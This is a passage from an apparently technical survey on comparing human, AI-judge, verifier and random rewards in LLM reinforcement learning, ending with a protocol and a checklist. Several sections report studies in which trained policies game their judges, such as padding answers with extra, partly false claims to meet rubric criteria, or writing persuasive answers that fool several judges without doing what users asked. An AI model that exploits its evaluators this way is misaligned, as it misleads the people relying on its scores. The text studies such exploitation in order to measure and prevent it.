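The researchers wanted to know what share of the credit a policy had just learned to earn was undeserved. Every 25 training steps, they graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, let $N^{(t)}_{i,k}$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint. Let $J^{(t)}_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it, and let $w_{i,k}$ be its weight in the rubric. Then

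$$\text{exploitation rate}(t)=\frac{\sum_{i,k}w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}\,J^{(t)}_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k}w_{i,k}\,N^{(t)}_{i,k}}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the panel unanimously rejects the criterion with weight 3 and one with weight 1. The exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The weak judge's scores rose throughout. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, so the policy improved for a while before further gains in reward stopped reflecting improvement. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with the weak judge, also started near 39% and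 rose by about 25 points.

The rise in these rates is better evidence than their level. An inconsistent judge will newly credit some criteria at every checkpoint even if the policy never changes, and many of those credits will be errors. This may explain part of the 39% and 63% at the first measurement, but it would not explain why the rate kept growing under one judge and stayed flat under the other.

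The panel is also an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. Panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The strong training judge did about as well, with 80.2 and 80.1 in the two subjects, so some of the credit that the panel rejected in its runs may have been deserved. The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5, only 4 to 6 points below the strong judge, but gave about seven times as many incorrect credits during training. A modest gap in accuracy before training can therefore become a large one once a policy optimizes against the judge.

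Both training judges come from OpenAI, as does GPT-5.4 on the panel. A panel member that shared the judges' blind spots would accept the same bad answers. An answer counts as an error only if the whole panel rejects it, so one such member is enough to keep an error out of the count. The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds for a related reason.

They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that score. These results agree with the panel, though the HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, is another OpenAI model.

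Using a different model as evaluator may not be enough if all graders make the same kinds of errors. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit incorrectly. The judge accepted part of a multi-part criterion in 36.0% of cases, credited something the answer only implied in 34.6%, and accepted a related but different point in 29.4%. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, which suggests that the errors come from grading by rubric rather than from one model's quirks.

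One of their diagnostics needs no outside evaluator. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sampled answers, and measured how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric in view. If $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token with and without it, the measure is the average of

$$\ell^{\text{prompt}}-\ell^{\text{cond}}$$

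The measure is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy's answers without the rubric become more like its answers with it. Within each run, it correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Under the weak judge, stopping at the measure's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, while stopping at the training judge's peak gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below. The improvement is small, and the measure assumes that the rubric is worth following.

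### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues next varied only whether the evaluators saw the rubric. The three panel models compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. The two versions of the panel agreed on only 27.8% of the 432 prompts where neither tied.

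The rubric-free ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the policy had changed.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy had learned to write longer answers with more claims, some of them false. Average length grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. About 90% of the rubric weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalizes errors or forbidden content. By the end, the policy satisfied 42.5% of the criteria that reward inclusion, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the criteria that penalize errors or forbidden content than at the start. The paper presents this as a correlation, and testing the explanation would require training on a rubric with different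 weights.

The rubric-free panel is not neutral either. It was instructed to treat conciseness as a quality in its own right, to "pay special attention to factual correctness", and to rank a short accurate answer above a long one with several mistakes. Those instructions penalize what the rubric had encouraged. This suggests that the evaluator's instructions can reverse a result even when the evaluating models stay the same. The two evaluations agreed more often on HealthBench prompts (58.5% of the untied ones), whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding errors.

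Using a stronger judge reduced the loss of quality but didn't eliminate it. In rubric-free ratings, overall quality fell by 2.26 points for the medical policy trained with the weak judge and by 0.95 for the one trained with the strong judge. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. Each condition had one training run, so it is unclear how much these figures would change with another seed.

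Many comparisons of reward sources repeat this design by accident. Researchers write one prompt describing a good answer and use it both to produce the AI labels and to evaluate the results. A different evaluator model would still apply the definition of quality that was used to train the AI arm but not the human arm.

### When two judges agree and both are wrong

In the invented grid, a high score off the diagonal was evidence of a real gain. That inference fails if the policy has found something that works on several evaluators. Liu, Yu and colleagues encountered this problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026).

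They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, whose verdicts stood in for the truth, as a large reward model's did for Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The gold judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. Some of these small judges output a score immediately, while the reasoning judges first wrote an analysis, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's analyses. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, with no drift penalty. Both the small judge and the gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

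Nearly every policy ended close to the maximum score from its own training judge. The gold judge's scores for policies trained with non-reasoning judges rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, and adding a drift penalty didn't prevent it. Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving under the gold judge, with a steep rise after 700 to 1,000 steps, so reasoning judges appeared to work.

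When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to write answers that persuaded the judge without doing what the user had asked. This pattern was consistent across the examples they inspected from one policy. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the strategy didn't help, and the strategy also worked on a judge that had no role in the training. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 scored an 8-billion-parameter policy at 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both.

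The training judges learned from the gold judge's analyses, so the gold judge was not an independent evaluator. When the researchers trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without those analyses to imitate, the gold judge again marked down the resulting policies. They conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training a good judge. The study didn't test another possible explanation, that a judge trained to reason like the gold judge also inherits its weaknesses, so outputs that fool the smaller training judge also fool the gold judge.

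The judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted the training results. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge reached a Krippendorff's α of 0.88 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 0.86, but only the non-reasoning judge produced policies that the gold judge rejected.

### Evaluators related to a policy through its training text

An evaluator can also be related to a policy it never scored during training. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the model judging a policy also wrote the policy's training answers, or is related to the model that did. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and used SFT to train copies of a small model on each set of answers. Then they had the three teacher models judge the students against each other.

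Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$ when it competes with the student of model $j$, and let $\bar W_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

The score is zero when the two judges agree and positive when each favors its own student. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini, with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral as the student, to test how the score depends on the relationship between judge and teacher.

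| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

In a symmetrical case, a score of 23.6% means a student wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other. The decline down the table probably overstates the effect of distance, because the judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker. Noisier verdicts pull every win rate toward 50%, which lowers the score regardless of the relation.

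The score was close to zero for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. This may mean that neither judge favored its own student, or that the two have similar preferences. The score measures disagreement between judges, so it can't detect a bias they share.

The effect depends heavily on how the policy learned. The experiment that gave 23.6% after SFT gave only 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini instead supplied preference labels for DPO. So in a comparison of human and AI labels, who wrote the example answers may be a bigger risk than who labeled the preferences. If both arms start from the same SFT checkpoint, any advantage from its style is roughly the same for both, but an AI arm whose preferred answers come mostly from the judge's own model family has an additional advantage. The low DPO figure is less reassuring about long reinforcement learning against a live judge, which Li and colleagues did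 not test and where the studies of rubrics and of reasoning judges found large gaps.

Researchers can't rely on an evaluator to detect its own students' answers. The teachers did about as well as guessing at this, while a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which student wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style before judging cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. Rewriting is a useful check, but it also removes any real improvement in style.

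The usual remedy is a panel of unrelated judges, but its accuracy depends on its members. In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch took a majority vote of three models from different developers on 80 chatbot conversations. The panel matched the reference labels 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best member alone. Another member, a small Llama model, scored only 19.4%.

### Human raters and verifiers as their own examiners

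The human arm has the same problem when researchers hire evaluators from the pool that supplied the training labels and give them the same guidelines. If those raters reward a confident tone and seldom check facts, the policy learns to sound confident, and other raters from the same pool will approve. Evaluators from a different background may not, just as Jha's experts often chose different labels than the crowd workers did. Researchers should therefore specify which humans the human column of a grid refers to, and use evaluators who did no labeling and have time to check what they read.

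Human evaluation can also favor the AI arm. To validate their judges, Zhang and colleagues had people review 100 rubric verdicts from the QUBRIC experiments, with the judges' labels and reasoning visible. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human labels on 86% of items. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing existing labels may have influenced the annotators. Evaluators avoid this influence when they can't see any model's verdict and don't know which arm wrote an answer.

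A verifier arm has an advantage when the program that gave the rewards also scores the test. Suppose the verifier reads only final answers written in a particular format. After training, the verifier arm solves 60% of the test problems and uses the right format 99% of the time, while the human arm solves 62% but uses the format only 85% of the time. If format and correctness are independent, the program scores the verifier arm at 59.4% and the human arm at 52.7%, so the verifier arm appears to lead by 6.7 points when it is actually 2 points behind. A second checker that accepts more formats, or a person reading a sample of the rejected answers, would uncover the mistake.

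Limits on answer length can penalize the verifier arm instead. Zhang and colleagues tested a maths-trained policy on MuSR, a story-reasoning benchmark that accepts only exact matches. Without a length penalty in training, the policy's reasoning averaged 62,000 characters, the limit cut off 66% of its MuSR outputs, and it scored 52.1. With the penalty it scored 65.5, slightly above the starting model's 64.5. The first score therefore largely reflected whether the policy finished within the limit.

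### Adjusting for length

Evaluators often prefer longer answers, and training often makes answers longer. The usual correction, which Dubois and colleagues introduced for AlpacaEval in 2024 and Lee and colleagues also tried on their summaries, estimates how often a policy would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. In its simplest form, researchers fit a logistic regression to the evaluator's verdicts:

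$$\Pr(\text{win on prompt }i)=\sigma(a+b\,\ell_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the policy's answer length minus the opponent's, in standard deviations. The coefficient $b$ measures how much the evaluator's verdict depends on length, and $\sigma$ is the function from the preference loss. Setting $\ell_i=0$ gives the adjusted win rate, $\sigma(a)$. If $a=0.2$ and $b=0.5$, a policy whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer wins about 67% of the time, but its adjusted win rate is 55%. AlpacaEval's version adds a term for the difficulty of each prompt.

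Adjusting for length can hide a real improvement, because training itself changes length. Suppose a reward source teaches a policy to warn users about drug interactions. Its answers to questions about medicines become longer and win 80% of comparisons. Its answers to all other questions don't change, so the lengths match and the policy wins half the time. The regression estimates a 50% win rate at equal length, and the improvement disappears because the regression can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the added length.

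Correcting for length can also hide harm. The rubric-free judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study marked the trained policy down for padding. If longer answers tend to lose, $b$ is negative, and the value at equal length is higher than the raw win rate. The adjusted figure would then remove the penalty for padding that users would still have to read.

When length changes this much, the adjusted win rate may also describe answers that the policy never writes. If nearly every answer is two or three times as long as its opponent's, few comparisons lie near $\ell_i=0$, and the estimate depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. Researchers can check this by counting the prompts on which the two answers are similar in length and comparing the win rate on those prompts with the adjusted one.

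An evaluator may wrongly reward features other than length. AlpacaEval 2 already reduces the influence of length, but Li and colleagues still found leakage of 18% to 20% on it for the pairs of models that leaked most. Arena-Hard offers a similar control for length and formatting. Liu and colleagues trained a policy with a pairwise reasoning judge. Although the policy was not doing what users had asked, it beat the baseline more than 95% of the time without the control and still scored 90.8% and 86.2% with it.

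## Control runs and a protocol for a clean comparison

Reinforcement learning can raise a policy's score for reasons unrelated to the reward source. Training changes how the policy sets out its reasoning, how confident it is and how reliably it follows the test's format, and some of these changes help whatever the rewards were. A control run with random rewards measures this part of the gain.

### Training on coin flips

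With GRPO, the control differs from a verifier run in one step. The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, and a program flips a coin for each answer, without reading it, to set the reward at 1 or 0. The algorithm then turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the coin rewards five answers out of eight, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484, so the five get +0.77 each and the other three get −1.29. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, proved that these advantages are symmetric around zero. Over many flips, training pushes a correct answer down as much as up.

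*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that coin-flip rewards give the policy no information about which answers are correct. The proof requires that every other training decision, including when to stop and which checkpoint to keep, also be made without the verifier. Researchers can easily break this condition by keeping the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which lets the answer key influence the control.

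*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reported that rewarding answers by coin flip produced most of the gain that correct rewards did. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that had seen a great deal of maths in pretraining, on competition-style problems for 300 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by 29.1 points with a verifier and by 21.4 points with coin flips. Random rewards given with a probability of 70%, 30% or even 0.1% still produced gains of 15 to 20 points.

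The effect mostly did not appear in other model families. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards left the scores of Llama and OLMo2 models flat or lowered them. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, verifier rewards clearly outperformed the other rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle.

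### Why random rewards can help

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a behavior learned in pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model could not run it. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and the rest 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, switching every answer to code would have raised the score from 49.4% to 60.9%, about half of the gain.

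Shao and colleagues attributed the shift to clipping. GRPO usually stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set proportion, often 20%, in one round of updates. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore gain 10 percentage points, while one at 1% can gain only 0.2, so strong habits have more room to grow. When they turned clipping off, the gain did not appear within 650 steps, but the results of unclipped runs with other random seeds rose or fell by chance.

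Chen and colleagues repeated the test and found nearly the opposite. Their unclipped runs often improved, and some clipped runs got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence than the runs, because the ordinary part should mostly cancel over many coin flips, while a small bias from clipping in a constant direction would add up.

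Another explanation is contamination, where the test problems were in the model's pretraining text. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, both scored zero. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on arithmetic problems they had generated. Correct rewards gave steady gains, and random rewards made training unstable without reliably improving the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that uninformative rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

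Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues found large gains on problems that they had generated. They trained successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic word problems. At the end of the main pretraining stage, verifier rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly into the next stage, which added more task-focused text, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points. Across twelve checkpoints from that later stage, however, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three.

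They also separated the effect of the starting model from that of answer quality. They trained an earlier and a later checkpoint on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more regardless of which one had written the answers (4.5 points against 0.6, and 13.7 against 2.9). When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Random rewards seem to strengthen abilities that the model already has and that the prompt elicits.

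This account fits the gains that Chen and colleagues saw in two models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family, QwQ-32B and a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The Llama evidence isn't clean, because the model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. Their own theory is that stronger policies lose less from random rewards. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers are correct, the expected loss of credit to correct answers, compared with a perfect verifier, is

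$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

In a group of 16, this is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when either 2 or 14 are correct, so the formula alone does not explain why weak models fail to benefit.

The choice of prompts also affects the results of training with random rewards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained with random rewards on 100 maths prompts. On 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, it barely improved on one maths benchmark and got worse on another. OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K after training on 100 maths prompts, while its general knowledge and instruction-following hardly changed. On 10,000 mixed prompts, all its abilities collapsed. Clay and colleagues attribute these differences to the breadth of the prompts, but the number of prompts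 and their subject also changed.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, calls the debate open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. A study of reward sources therefore needs to run its own random-reward control, with its own starting model, prompts and settings, rather than rely on a result from another paper.

### What a missing control hides

Without the control, researchers would credit the verifier with all 29.1 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The table shows how this error distorts comparisons between rewards. "Wrong labels" means the training set contained only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and the reward went to answers that matched that wrong answer.

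| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Share of the verifier's gain | Share after subtracting the random-reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier with correct answers | 29.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained model's majority vote | 27.1 | 93% | 74% |
| Wrong labels | 24.1 | 83% | 35% |
| Coin flips | 21.4 | 74% | 0% |

The claim that wrong labels recover 83% of the verifier's gain would be accurate but misleading, and the claim that an AI judge recovers most of a verifier's benefit can be misleading in the same way.

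If two arms share a starting model, prompts and training method, comparing them largely cancels out any gain that any reward would produce. The gain does not cancel if the arms use different training methods. For example, if the verifier arm is trained with GRPO and the human arm with DPO, only the verifier arm may get the gain, and researchers will then wrongly attribute it to the verifier.

Subtracting the random arm's score can also overstate a verifier's effect. Suppose a verifier raises a model like OLMo 3 from 86% to 88% on GSM8K, while random rewards lower it to 32%. The arms differ by 56 points, but the verifier improved the model by only 2. Studies should therefore compare every arm with both the untrained model and the random arm.

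*What Does "True Minus Random" Estimate?* (Gao, 2026) proposes another arm that rewards the most common answer in each group, to separate the benefit of making the policy more consistent from the benefit of knowing the right answer. In Gao's simulation, when the starting model's most common answer was right on 80% of problems, the verifier supplied only 5% of the difference between the true and random arms. When that answer was right on 35%, the majority reward made the policy worse and the verifier supplied all the gain. The simulation does not reproduce the puzzle it addresses, since random rewards changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The test on a real model covered 24 problems and selected among sampled answers without training. The extra arm is sensible, but this evidence does not justify applying the percentages to real studies.

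The untrained model needs to be measured as carefully as the trained ones. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported a much lower score for the starting model than its developers or standard evaluations did. Some trained policies scored below the correctly measured starting model. Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4% without training by making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python. According to their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt added 19.4 points and training on coin-flip rewards added 21.4, so changing the prompt gave most of the gain from training on noise.

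### How many runs and how many judgments

Runs of the same arm differ because the sampled answers and the order of the prompts differ. In one of Mao and colleagues' random-reward conditions, the best of 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points. A study with only one run could have reported a gain far from that average.

Suppose runs of each arm vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and each arm has five runs. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

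$$3\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}}\approx 1.90$$

With five runs per arm, the observed difference must be at least 2.31 standard errors, or 4.4 points, to pass the usual 5% test. A true gap of 4.4 points would reach that threshold only about half the time, and a true gap has to be about 6.1 points for an 80% chance of detection. Ten runs per arm lower the threshold to 2.8 points. Detecting a true gap of 2 points with 80% probability takes about 36 runs per arm.

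Using the same prompt order in matching runs of each arm helps if the results of those runs are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold for five pairs falls from 4.4 points to 3.7.

Human comparisons need their own arithmetic. To detect a win rate $p$ against an even 50%, with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) and a 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments is

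$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

For a win rate of 55%, this is $(0.980+0.418)^2/0.05^2$, about 780. For 52%, the numerator hardly changes but the denominator shrinks to $0.02^2$, so the number rises to about 4,900.

The judgments have to be independent. If three raters judge each of 260 prompts and their verdicts on a prompt correlate at 0.4, the 780 judgments carry only as much information as $780/(1+2\times0.4) \approx 430$ independent ones. Extra judgments also can't replace extra training runs. With one run per arm, 4,900 judgments can show that two particular policies differ, but the difference may come from the seed. Researchers should therefore train several runs per arm and spread the judgments over all of them.

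Comparing the arms head to head takes fewer judgments than comparing each with the starting model. Suppose the judge arm beats the starting model 64% of the time and the human arm beats it 60% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 2,300 judgments per arm, or 4,600 in all. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge arm would beat the human arm 54% of the time, and detecting that preference takes about 1,100 judgments.

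### The protocol

A clean comparison needs a task that every reward source can grade. Coding problems with hidden tests qualify, because programmers and an AI judge can each read two programs and pick the better one, and a verifier can run the tests.

Researchers should start by writing down the two or three main comparisons that will decide the study. A study with five arms has ten pairwise comparisons. Even if all the arms were equally good, there would be about a 29% chance that at least one pair would differ significantly at the 5% level. Choosing the main comparisons beforehand removes the temptation to build the paper around whichever difference turned out to be significant.

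To remove contamination, the problems should be newly written or generated, and Wu and colleagues' test with truncated prompts can check whether the starting model has memorized them. The starting model should also already solve some of them. Clay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one AIME problem that it solved 3.9% of the time. Pass-or-fail rewards raised this to 10.2%, while partial credit from a judge given five steps of the solution raised it to 92.2%. In a study with problems this hard, such a judge arm would win because it was given solution steps and awarded partial credit.

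Every arm should start from the same checkpoint, with the prompt that works best for the untrained model, so that no arm gets credit for learning the format. Researchers should repeat the main comparison on a model from another family, because a gain that appears only in Qwen models may come from their pretraining.

The starting model then writes the programs, and each source labels the same pairs. Tests can rank a pair only if one program passes and the other fails, so researchers should drop all other pairs from every arm. If the model solves 40% of the problems and successes are independent, 48% of pairs are usable, so 10,000 usable pairs require about 21,000 in total. The programmers and the AI judge should get the same instructions and the same ability to run the code, and neither should see the tests.

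Labels should be collected in nested sets of several sizes, such as 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000, so that learning curves can separate the effect of the source from the effect of label count. Paying programmers $60 an hour to label the largest set would cost $50,000 at five minutes per pair, which is probably the main limit on the design.

| Arm | What decides the reward | Route to the policy |
|---|---|---|
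| Human | Programmers' labels | Frozen reward model |
| Judge | AI judge's labels on the same pairs | Frozen reward model |
| Distilled verifier | Test results on the same pairs | Frozen reward model |
| Verifier | Tests run on each new program | Direct |
| Random | Coin flips | Direct |

The top three arms share a route and differ only in the source of the pair labels. Comparing the two verifier arms isolates the effect of the route, and comparing the verifier with the random arm shows how much the information in the tests contributes.

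Coin flips are a proper control only for the direct route. A reward model fitted to random labels gives the same program the same score every time, so training would push the policy in a consistent but arbitrary direction instead of letting it drift back and forth. Studies with enough resources should add a sixth arm with such a reward model, to control for the route that the human and judge arms take.

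A grader's strictness is the share of the untrained policy's programs that it rejects. Matching strictness across the arms removes differences in how often and on what scale they reward the policy. If the tests reject 70%, researchers can set a cutoff on each reward model's scores that also rejects 70%, and give a reward of 1 above it and 0 below. The coin should then reward 30% of programs at random. The cutoff discards fine distinctions that may be part of a source's value, so the study should also report runs with the raw scores.

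Coin-flip rewards given at the verifier's average rate can still produce more updates than the verifier's own rewards. Suppose the policy can't solve half the problems and solves the other half 60% of the time. The verifier then gives identical rewards, and so no update, in 51% of groups of eight, compared with 6% for coin flips. Researchers can match how often updates occur by shuffling the verifier's rewards within each group, which keeps the number of rewards but hides which programs earned them. Which problems produce updates still depends on the verifier, so shuffling is a less strict control for information than coin flips, and a careful study would run both.

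The arms should also match in drift from the starting model, which removes differences in optimization pressure. Researchers can take the last checkpoint from each run that falls within a drift limit set before training. This rule uses no evaluator, so it favors no reward source and doesn't violate the condition in Mao and colleagues' proof. More drift may be justified for arms with more labels, so the study should repeat the comparison at a second, looser limit.

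Three reference evaluators should score the final policies. The first is a second set of hidden tests, not used in any reward, which reveals programs written to pass particular tests. The second is a group of programmers who did no labeling and don't know which arm wrote each program. The third is a judge from a different developer than the training judge. Reporting every policy's score from every evaluator shows whether an arm leads only when the evaluator resembles its reward source.

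The full design takes 60 training runs on one starting model. The three reward-model arms at three label counts make nine configurations, the verifier, coin-flip and random-label arms add three more, and each configuration is run five times. Repeating the six arms on a second model, using only the largest label count, adds 30 runs. Five runs per configuration cannot resolve a gap under 4.4 points, so researchers who expect a smaller gap should test fewer label counts and divide the runs among fewer arms.

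### What the design cannot do

Tasks with answer keys may not represent tasks without them. On coding problems, tests come close to defining a good program, so human labels can only approximate them, whereas human judgment is the standard for a letter of complaint. If the verifier arm beats the human arm by 8 points on code, the result shows that tests identify working programs better than programmers do, but it gives little reason to expect the same ranking on letters.

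The filter on pairs makes this worse by dropping every pair in which both programs pass. Those are the cases where a programmer would choose the clearer or safer program, and where human labels might add most. The size of the random-reward gain may not carry over either, since Clay and colleagues' results changed so much with the prompts.

Researchers can also test the trained policies on a related task that has no answer key, such as explaining a program to a beginner, and have people compare the explanations blind. This measures how well training on code carries over, but it doesn't show how the reward sources would have compared if they had rewarded explanations directly. Researchers can train human and AI-judge arms on explanations, but they can't add a verifier arm or use tests to settle disagreements between the evaluators.

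The matched design also covers only the matched-label question. Answering the as-available question requires separate runs in which the judge scores new programs directly, with no cutoff on the scores.

### Checklist

| Stage | What to do | Confound it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Write down the estimand and the main comparisons before training | Choosing the most favorable gap afterwards |
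| Problems | Use new problems that the starting model sometimes solves; test for memorized ones | Contamination; a verifier arm with almost no signal |
| Starting model | Use one checkpoint for all arms and its best prompt; repeat on a second model family | Credit for learning the format; quirks of one model's pretraining |
| Pairs | Have every source label the same pairs; drop a pair from all arms or none | Different answer-writers and filters |
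| Labelers | Give raters and judge the same instructions and tools, and no tests | Unequal access to information |
| Label count | Train on several nested quantities | More labels mistaken for better labels |
| Route | Add a verifier distilled into a reward model | Frozen reward model against fresh scores |
| Random rewards | Run coin flips, and random labels for the reward-model route | Gains that any reward would produce |
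| Strictness | Make each grader reject the same share of the starting policy's answers | Different frequency and scale of rewards |
| Drift | Compare the arms at equal distance from the starting model | Different optimization pressure |
| Checkpoint | Fix a selection rule in advance that uses no evaluator | Lucky checkpoints; the answer key influencing the control |
| Evaluation | Use separate tests, blind programmers and an unrelated judge; report all scores | An evaluator that resembles one source |
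| Repeats | Plan the number of runs and judgments from the smallest gap that matters; report every run | Chance differences between seeds and raters |
| Scope | Name the tasks that the result covers | Extending results from tasks with keys to tasks without them |

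## Published comparisons of human and AI labels

Developers combined human and AI labels before anyone compared them. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, trains on human labels together with harmlessness labels from a language model that follows a written list of principles. Lee and colleagues point out that this work did not test which kind of label was better. Their own study, which appeared in 2023 and at ICML in 2024, trained separate policies on each kind. Later accounts of the result differ. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at a much lower cost, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports only that AI feedback can be competitive "in some settings", which fits the details of the experiment better.

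### Three tasks, two label sources

The study covered summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. It used existing human labels. OpenAI's raters had compared 92,000 pairs of summaries, and Anthropic's public data held more than 40,000 training pairs for each kind of dialogue. PaLM 2 L, the large version of a Google language model, relabeled the same pairs. For each source of labels, Lee and colleagues then trained a reward model and a policy, both starting from PaLM 2 XS, the extra-small version.

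The researchers had three human raters rank several policies' answers to each of about 2,000 held-out prompts, without ties, which gave about 18,000 ratings. For harmless dialogue, where many answers are equally safe, raters instead marked each answer as harmless or harmful. The figures in brackets are adjusted for answer length.

| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels | AI-label policy against human-label policy |
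|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the SFT model | 73% (61%) | 71% (59%) | 50% (47%) |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the SFT model | 64% (61%) | 63% (61%) | 52% (50%) |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers | 76% (78%) | 88% (91%) | not ranked |

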